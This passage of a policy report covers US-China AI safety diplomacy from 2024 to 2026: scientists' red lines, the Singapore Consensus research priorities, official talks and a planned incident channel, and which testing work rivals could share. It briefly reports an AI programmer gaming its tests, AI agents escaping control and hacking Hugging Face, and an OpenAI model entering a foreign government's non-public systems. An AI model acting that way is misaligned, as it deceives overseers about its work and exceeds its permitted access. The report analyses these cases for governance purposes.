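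The scientists asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal agreement and not just a voluntary promise. Trusted defenders would get early access to a powerful model so they could repair the flaws it found before attackers could use the model. Because nobody can recall a model whose weights anyone can download, the scientists recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of such models. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. For the first time, they named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

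By then, according to the statement, frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. That is close to the ability the scientists had wanted to rule out in Beijing two years earlier. They did not declare that anyone had crossed a red line, and the term does not appear in the London text.

The Beijing line on cyberattacks made no exception for governments, so a state that accepted it would have had to give up its own autonomous cyber weapons. The London proposals concern attackers outside government, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up such weapons. This change made the agenda politically easier, though delaying a release would still be expensive for developers. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had turned to attackers outside government a few months earlier.

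### Why the scientists could agree so early

The participants were not a random sample of AI researchers, because the organisers invited people to work on reducing extreme risks, and a scientist who thinks those risks are imaginary has little reason to attend a two-day meeting about them in Beijing. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also show that 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement, including a few of the organisers' own staff. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, which should not be very surprising given who attended.

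The wider profession disagreed far more. Some experts think loss of control within several years is implausible and others think it likely, according to an international scientific report quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A meeting representing this whole range of opinion could hardly have agreed on the Oxford statement in three days.

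The signatories also had no power to commit a government. Professors could demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety without having to find the money themselves. ByteDance's head of research signed too, but nothing indicates that ByteDance accepted the target. The scientists were able to discuss international audits in 2024 because none of them would have to admit the auditors.

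Their choice of subject also helped. An AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it as easily as that country's rival, and none of the red lines singles out one side's weapons or policies. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares the dialogues to Pugwash, an earlier scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But Soviet and American scientists had divided along national lines over nuclear test monitoring, where each technical answer favoured one government. IDAIS has mostly avoided such questions and has not discussed, for example, which country should slow down first.

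### What agreement among the convinced can show

A sceptic could object that agreement among people who were already worried about AI is weak evidence of what states want. Some evidence supports this objection. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that during UN consultations on AI governance, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists' priorities are therefore a poor guide to those of foreign ministries.

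The organisers have not claimed otherwise. In 2023 they said they aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and lay the foundations for further cooperation. This is a partial reply, since it implies that the scientists prepare proposals and other people have to persuade the states. But it works only if the proposals reach officials who can use them.

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The officials may only have been polite, but Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, quoting the Financial Times, describes their presence as a sign of tacit government endorsement. The scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai dialogue. Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and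 a member of the Politburo, though the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

The organisers mention no similar meeting with senior American officials. In Venice the group presented its statement to policymakers, but the organisers name only one of them, former Irish president Mary Robinson. So the dialogues give some evidence that the Chinese government was willing to listen, and almost none about the American government.

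### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on a list of research priorities, a less dramatic goal. Eight scientists planned the document, and six of them, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, had already signed IDAIS statements. Mostly the same people were therefore leading a hard-first process and something close to an easy-first one at the same time.

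Song and colleagues sort safety research into three types, according to when it is useful.

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without an AI system's help. This category also includes secure ways for outsiders to test a model without seeing its inner workings, and without the developer seeing the tests.
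- Development covers how to state what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. One problem is that a system may satisfy the letter of its instructions, as when an AI programmer found ways to pass its tests without solving the problems.
- Control covers what people do once a system is in use, such as monitoring it, switching it off or tracing copies of it across the internet.

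To choose these subjects, the planners started from the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and 13 research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and British and American government bodies. They sent a draft to everyone attending, revised it several times, kept the points with broad support and left out policy altogether.

They marked some topics on the list as "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain by sharing its results even with competitors. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Examples in AI include some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and thresholds for unacceptable danger. Sometimes a developer can share only a narrow part of its work. A company may want to warn others that a new system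 could help criminals, but the technique for drawing out the system's most dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed as individuals, alongside staff of several government safety institutes. The second meeting, in May 2026, also had contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. This was a much wider group than IDAIS had assembled, and it agreed on less. The scientists in Beijing had said what developers must prove before releasing a model, while the Singapore contributors mostly said what researchers should learn to measure. An organiser who chooses participants because they share a concern can get strong demands early, but the people who would have to agree to those demands may be absent.

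Loss of control was on both agendas. The Singapore participants could include it because they agreed to study how to assess the danger without having to agree on how great it was. Participants can discuss a hard subject in an early meeting if they frame it as a research question, but this also lets them put off deciding what to do about the answer.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth category, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues also call for clear red lines on loss of control, and for hardware that would let companies or even states prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. They attribute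 the new priorities mainly to a year of rising misuse and more capable systems, so the change is weak evidence that earlier cooperation made it possible to discuss harder subjects.

### Uptake and results

The statements' influence is easiest to document through citations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements. This shows that people at the agency knew about the statements, but not that any government adopted their proposals.

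The best candidate for a practical result of the dialogues is a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published in July 2025. They set red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, among other dangers, and the laboratory tested 18 models against them. The list covers four of the five Beijing red lines, and a researcher from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. The laboratory's director first proposed red lines publicly about four months after the Beijing meeting. However, Concordia AI describes both the framework and the dialogues without linking them, and compares the framework to similar ones elsewhere.

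Other developments in China fit the scientists' recommendations equally well but have no documented link to them.

- By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. The state-affiliated institute that promotes these commitments employs two signatories of the Shanghai statement, but the commitments do not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.
- Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* *Institute*, call the new China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal development. It appeared five months after the scientists in Venice had urged states to fund such institutes, but several other countries already had one.
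- In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for countries to form a widely accepted global framework for governing AI as soon as possible, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The scientists had asked for global governance too, as had many other people.

There is no public evidence that the American government has adopted anything from either process. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), but no published evidence links that decision to the scientists. No leading developer appears to have accepted the target of spending a third of its research budget on safety.

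Influence is even harder to trace for the Singapore Consensus, because its planners took the priorities partly from the developers' own agendas. If OpenAI now does research on one of these priorities, it may be following its earlier plans. No funder or company has publicly said it changed its budget because of the document.

Both processes have continued so far. IDAIS has met five times in two and a half years, twice in China, and has survived a change of American president. Neither process has yet lost its main sponsor, as the South China Sea workshops did.

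IDAIS made its clearest progress on harder subjects in its first year, when the scientists went from calling for red lines to describing how states might verify one another's claims. The Shanghai statement added little on enforcement, and in London the group turned to a subject where the two governments' interests conflict less. The scientists have not yet published a detailed design for the international body they keep proposing.

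Neither process is known to have changed what a government or developer did. A shortage of research is only part of the reason. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. For sexual abuse images, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

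## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in May 2024 and their next known session in September 2026. Between those meetings, the two presidents agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, which is still the most definite result of the official (Track 1) talks. The talks that resumed in 2026 are part of a much larger trade negotiation and are led by different people.

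| Date | Place | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Two separate summaries |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | First AI session inside the trade consultations |
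| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A named dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

### The Geneva meeting

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva in May 2024, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The science ministry, the internet regulator and other Chinese agencies with technical knowledge of AI had only supporting roles, according to the Geopolitechs commentary *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump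 Visit*.

The two governments had chosen their delegates for different purposes. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. A diplomat responsible for the whole relationship has good reason to raise its worst current dispute, and in AI that dispute was over chips. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. The Chinese delegates objected strongly to these controls. The Americans, who had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, complained about the misuse of AI, including by China.

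The chip controls were Washington's main action on Chinese AI, so a discussion of AI risks that left them out must have looked lopsided to Beijing. Egypt had a similar complaint about Israel's nuclear weapons in the Middle East talks, but China, unlike Egypt, is not known to have held up other work because of it.

The delegations also differed over who should make international rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The Americans did not endorse that and preferred to speak of building a global consensus instead of setting rules or standards.

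Each government published its own summary. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs judges this leniently, treating the Geneva meeting as preparation for later talks and its calm tone as an achievement when relations were bad.

That is a fair point, but the choice of delegations suggests that the governments had not settled what the meeting was for. Regional diplomats can say little about how to test an AI model, and trade disputes are outside the remit of specialists in AI risk. At a preparatory meeting, the governments could have agreed to send delegations with similar expertise and picked one or two subjects. A month after the actual meeting, the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue met in Bali and recommended a similar approach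 for the official talks.

The Geneva talks are poor evidence on whether to open with easy or hard subjects, because the delegations covered a wide range of subjects, each raised its main grievance, and no subject really came first. They later agreed to hold a second round but had not held it when Biden left office.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

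Hardly any subject has higher stakes, and the two governments had not first built up a programme of cooperation on easier ones. Officials had met once on AI, without result. Experts had discussed the same principle in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which may have helped a little. The statement is a counterexample to the view that governments must work through harmless subjects before they can agree on a dangerous one.

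The promise is a weaker counterexample than the seismic stations in Kazakhstan because it required so little. China did not have to say how many warheads it had, and the United States did not have to accept mutual vulnerability or limit its missile defences. A government that secretly intended to automate its nuclear forces could have made the same promise just as readily. The promise's narrow scope probably explains its success better than the order of topics does. The leaders chose a single decision from a large and disputed subject, and they happened to agree on it already.

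The statement also leaves out much of what could go wrong. Suppose an AI system that reads satellite and radar data reports two hundred incoming missiles, rates its confidence at 99% and recommends immediate retaliation. The president has a few minutes and no other source of information. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision and both governments have kept their word, even if the missiles never existed. To cover this case, officials would have to discuss what AI may do in early warning and in advising commanders. That would mean describing parts of their command systems, which is much more to ask of them. Verification would also be difficult, since neither side can inspect the other's software by satellite.

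### The restart in Beijing

Washington remained lukewarm about AI talks after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Geopolitechs, although many observers had expected him to revive them. Geopolitechs writes that the real negotiations were about chip exports and access to computing power. The unofficial channel was busier, with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which is close to Track 1.5, meeting five times between the Geneva talks and September 2026.

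Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a country the United States was competing with.

Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would include criminals and terrorists. He said Anthropic's Mythos model was a sudden jump in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. This suggests that advances in AI did much to restart the talks, but relations had also begun to improve, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

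China had avoided official talks during the nuclear dialogues, but on AI it announced the dialogue while the American president hesitated. Trump attributed his hesitation to competition, and in the same interview he said that the United States was leading "by a lot". A country that believes it is ahead has less to gain from restraint, while the country behind may welcome both limits on the leader and the status of an equal partner. But the American lead cannot fully explain the reversal, because Bessent was just as sure of it and did not consider it an obstacle to talks.

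### September: tariffs, then AI

The first session took place on Sunday 20 September 2026, when economic officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that they discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI. The meeting was also the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists the rest of the agenda as tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

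China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. It named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads, according to China National Radio's *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026). Two years after Geneva, the governments were thus starting a new series of AI talks, led by neither the foreign ministry's America department nor the National Security Council.

Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). According to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he wanted the two sides to work towards agreement on the main risks, and he listed AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, especially those in cyberspace. He also discussed a recent case in which AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed OpenAI's management for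 that attack and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

In 2020, an organiser of expert talks might well have considered loss of control of AI a remote and divisive subject. By September 2026, a treasury secretary could raise it at a trade meeting because it had happened to a company well known in the industry. The subject became easier for diplomats to discuss because the danger had become more visible. How difficult a subject is can change faster than an agenda planned for several years.

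The presidents met later that week. On 24 September Trump posted that AI would come up but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The visit still produced an agreement to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed them on the Chinese side.

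The US and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The US announcement described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November", while the Chinese one described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and Berkowitz (2026) put it in quotation marks in the headline *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

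The difference in names may be harmless, but it could cause disagreement over which incidents the channel covers. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents", while the American text uses "SI incidents", and researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people. If a simple image-recognition program on a Chinese patrol drone mistook an American ship for a target, the Chinese wording would plainly cover it, but an American official might reasonably ask whether the program counted as super intelligence. The experts who had compiled glossaries since 2023 had worked on this sort of problem.

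### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Before the next summit, Bessent described a more specific agenda. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises the plan as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed these American expectations.

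The dispute over chips resumed immediately. On 12 November, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new rules also affected overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. After the summit, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) still listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

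Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. According to the official Chinese account, reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. He told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he spoke against global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

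Bessent made the largest claim a day later on CNBC, saying that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a second wording from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

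Warships of both navies carry guns that can fire on an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would forbid those guns, while the second would allow them and would also let a swarm of drones choose its own targets once an officer had ordered the operation. Only the first would require either military to give up something it has. It seems unlikely that the two presidents agreed to give up their ships' automatic defences, since no one else has mentioned it.

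There is also less evidence for this agreement than for the one in Lima, where the White House published the leaders' sentence. In the Chinese account, Xi's remark about human control is general and does not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

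It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round. The Reuters and Xinhua reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but no session of the dialogue, so there is no list of delegates or agenda to examine. Officials may have met without publicity, the governments may have treated the presidents' exchange as the round, or they may have missed the date they set in September. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

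### AI safety in the trade channel

The trade channel's leaders can get decisions, which helps explain why a treasury secretary announced an agreement about weapons. He Lifeng is a vice premier and Bessent a cabinet secretary, and both had been preparing meetings between the presidents all year. The delegation leaders in Geneva were several ranks lower. Within a week of the first session on AI in New York, both presidents had approved a dialogue and an incident channel, whereas the Geneva talks had not led to a second meeting.

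Officials also have to keep holding trade consultations because tariff arrangements expire, so a subject on the agenda comes up again even if no one is enthusiastic about it.

Trade talks could, at least in theory, produce a deal that combines AI safety with trade, because each side can offer something the other wants. At Geneva, China raised its complaint about chips with officials who had not come to bargain. In trade talks, China might accept an exchange of safety tests that it found intrusive in return for lower tariffs, and the United States might relax a minor restriction in return for serious reporting of incidents.

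There is no sign of such a bargain so far, and Bessent may not be able to offer the part China wants most, because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Reuters reported differences over those rules between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Treasury, which Bessent played down. He also said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. If he meant it, he was keeping safety out of any bargain, even though the same people negotiate both.

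That separation would be wise, because if a tariff cut can secure progress on safety, a new tariff can lead a government to withhold cooperation on safety. If the tariff truce collapsed and China suspended the consultations, the incident channel could stop operating when a misunderstanding was most likely, much as the official nuclear talks stopped in 2008. In Shenzhen, the presidents put off deciding the future of the tariff truce until their December meeting.

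The other weakness is that treasury and commerce officials lack the relevant expertise. They can open a dialogue, but the people who test AI models and plan military operations would have to conduct the detailed discussions. If the trade negotiators keep the subject to themselves, the talks could repeat the mistake made in Geneva, this time with more senior officials.

This channel handles many issues at once. In the interview in which Bessent announced the military agreement, he also discussed tariffs, the most advanced chip China may buy, and "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He thought the best defence against those models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Chinese official would have found some reassurance in the interview, but only alongside these other subjects.

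### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is the most practical thing the governments have agreed on. Bessent says either government could use it to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. It is a classic confidence-building measure. The governments sensibly agreed to it without first settling rules for autonomous weapons, although the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had once thought those rules had to come first.

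The two governments have published very little about how the channel would operate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, two days before the Shenzhen summit, it was still unclear what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, and what either side should do after an alert.

The first of these was easier for Washington and Moscow. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials can usually tell whether an incident involves a nuclear weapon, but there is no similarly natural boundary for AI incidents.

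In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's records had been accessed. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the incident warranted a call to Beijing. An American company had lost control of what its model was doing, and the model had intruded on a foreign government, but it did no known damage and no Chinese system was involved.

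A low reporting threshold would produce many alerts, each of which would be embarrassing to admit and might give a rival's intelligence service a useful clue. A high threshold might delay the warning until after the victim had noticed the intrusion and drawn its own conclusions. The obvious compromise is to report any incident that reaches the other country's systems or that the other country could mistake for an attack. This would cover the incidents most likely to cause a crisis, though not the Australian case.

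A government can also report only what it knows. The companies that run the models usually learn of an incident first, and Bessent said in May that everything they did with the American government on safety was voluntary. Unless companies are required to report incidents promptly, the American government may not know about one in time to tell China. If a criminal in a third country modifies a Chinese model that anyone can download, and then loses control of it, the Chinese government may first hear about it from the victim.

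Staffing problems have made hotlines fail before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A line for AI incidents would need people on duty at night who understand both the language and the technology, and who have permission to answer during a quarrel. It also matters which institution hosts them, because a trade ministry has little experience of emergencies and a military command might treat every message as a possible deception.

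The hardest gap to fill is the procedure after an alert. If an American laboratory's AI agent got into the control network of a Chinese power company, Washington might tell Beijing that it was an accident. China's engineers could see that the intrusion came from American machines but not whether it was intended, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

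The sender could make the message more credible by including something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses of the machines involved, a way to shut the agent out, or a record of its actions. This is a practical use of the theory of costly signals. Even with little trust in each other, the two governments could agree in advance on what a warning must contain and how soon a second message must follow, then rehearse the procedure. But such an alert also exposes the weakness the agent found, so the receiver would need to know that the sender had not kept a copy for later use.

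### The four tests, provisionally

The official talks stopped after one round, although both governments had said they wanted to continue, and resumed only under another American president. They have since been slightly more durable. China did not call off the Shenzhen meeting when Washington tightened the chip controls three days beforehand. But this was only a mild test of the talks, because relations were improving and Xi had his own reasons for wanting a successful summit in China.

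The evidence of progress on harder subjects depends on how reliable Bessent's account is. If the presidents did agree in Shenzhen on human involvement in major military operations, they extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to conventional ones, where armed forces have more systems to constrain and more reason to resist. But the leaders took both steps themselves, and there is no sign that meetings between officials prepared either one. Those officials have kept to dangers that both governments already fear, and there has been no progress on chips.

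There has been little uptake so far. American policy already contained the nuclear principle in 2022, and neither government has explained how it would apply the newer one. Both presidents have approved the incident channel, which no unofficial dialogue could have done. The channel will count as uptake once the two governments name the people who run it and send a first test message.

Neither government is known to have delayed a model, changed a weapon or relaxed an export rule because of these talks. If one government told the other about an incident it could have kept secret, that would be the first real chance to observe a change in conduct.

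## AI safety subjects proposed for early meetings

Researchers in both countries have plenty of suggestions for where the new official dialogue and its incident channel should start. Many of these respond to the fear that cooperation on safety will teach a rival something it can use, a fear that helped end the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

### Four risks of working with a rival

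Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, break this fear down into four risks.

- Joint work may make AI more powerful everywhere. Safety research often has a capability externality, a gain in a system's general power that comes as a side effect. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, make it less likely to cause harm but also more useful.
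- The rival in particular may catch up, which matters most to the country that believes it is ahead.
- The work may expose secrets outside AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-enabled attack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- A partner may use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

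| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm a known claim | Small, for the same reason | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Few, unless the text is very detailed | No access to systems, but states may slant the rules |
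| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could notice | Details of existing national systems | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, though developers may train for the test | Testing techniques may also improve a model | Many in cyber offence, few in tests for bias | Few from shared questions, more from joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols the less challenging areas. A verification method checks a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Checking that figure doesn't reveal how to train a better model. A protocol, such as a standard for reporting incidents, mostly contains what all the parties already know.

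The ratings cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against work in the other two areas. The rating for verification also applies to research on methods, which is much easier to accept than a rival's inspectors in a data centre. Protocols score well because nobody has to reveal anything new, but for the same reason a government's willingness to write one is weak evidence of its intentions. Countries may also compete to shape protocols. Under world trade rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of their own. Bucknall and colleagues describe how this has helped China impose some telecommunications standards, largely shaped by Chinese firms, on foreign companies, though they consider such misuse an exception.

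### Earlier advice for unofficial talks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had published similar advice earlier. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) was written for organisers of unofficial meetings, mainly between American and Chinese technical experts, to discuss AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It draws on the Pugwash conferences, handbooks for Track II organisers, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed precautions for genetic engineering.

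Their case for technical sessions is a version of the easy-first argument. They reason that technical problems more often have a right answer, and that people who work on them together form habits that make later policy talks more constructive. They also recommend compiling glossaries, partly because doing so is itself a form of cooperation. They suggest avoiding military uses of AI as a subject, because it tends to make people think in terms of winning and losing.

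The older cases only partly support this advice. Soviet and American seismologists split along national lines even over questions that had right answers, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue opened with military AI and is still meeting. Avoiding the subject of weapons may suit a meeting of machine-learning researchers, who know little about them, but it is not a general rule.

Guest and colleagues were also worried about leaks of technical knowledge. The risk of leaks may lead employers to forbid their staff to attend. Leaks could also speed up progress, which leaves less time to prepare, and help more organisations learn to build powerful systems, which makes coordination harder. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set a rule against sharing technical specifics, invite people who will follow it, and keep the discussion conceptual.

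IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* later listed subjects that experts could discuss without much danger of this kind, including developers' experience with audits, lessons from national regulation, ways accidents could happen, and methods for detecting unusual behaviour by an AI system. The list also includes red lines and new international institutions, which are among the most divisive subjects in the field. Being able to discuss a ban without revealing secrets does not make it easier for governments to agree to one.

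### Terms and risk categories

Discussing definitions carries the least risk of a leak. Both governments have an interest in doing so, because they understand "meaningful human control" differently and probably understand other phrases differently too.

The United States and China have more common ground on AI risks than their political quarrel suggests. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, about two thirds were Chinese, and one of the main American sources was an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. They also note that the second Trump administration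 at first avoided the word "safety", so the United States may drop a shared term after an election.

Rival powers can also use similar words for different aims. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreigners as well as protecting users.

Experts have already compiled general glossaries of AI terms, so a more useful first product would be a single page with one practical purpose, such as defining an AI incident, a near miss and a severe incident for the new channel. Bilingual AI researchers could draft it, but government lawyers should take part because ministries would have to apply the definitions. A deadline would help, since American and Chinese nuclear experts spent years on vocabulary.

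### Methods for testing models

Discussing how to test AI models can be riskier than it sounds, because some tests are as sensitive as the abilities they measure. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, for example, testers need a set of tasks, a technique for getting the model's best possible performance, and a key for grading the answers.

The grading key, the technique, the tasks and the score could each help a rival or a terrorist. The grading key has to contain correct answers, so on this subject it is partly a set of instructions. The technique may improve the model at other work. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found valuable but which also made models much better at many ordinary tasks. The tasks alone would let engineers trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress. If the testers disclose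 the score, a rival learns how capable the country's systems are.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose that the two countries share how they run tests but not what the tests contain. They apply this rule to three kinds of work.

| Work | What the two sides could discuss | What each would keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards | How to set up the experiments, and when to let another AI model do the attacking | The attacks that succeed |
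| Laboratory studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous procedures | Laboratory security, and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials | How experts get useful help from the model, and the biological or chemical details |
| Safeguards | Filters and usage limits outside the model | Methods that depend on the model's inner workings |

The rule is sensible, but method and content are sometimes hard to separate. A biologist who explains why a harmless bacterium is a good substitute for a dangerous one may reveal which steps in making a weapon the testers consider hardest.

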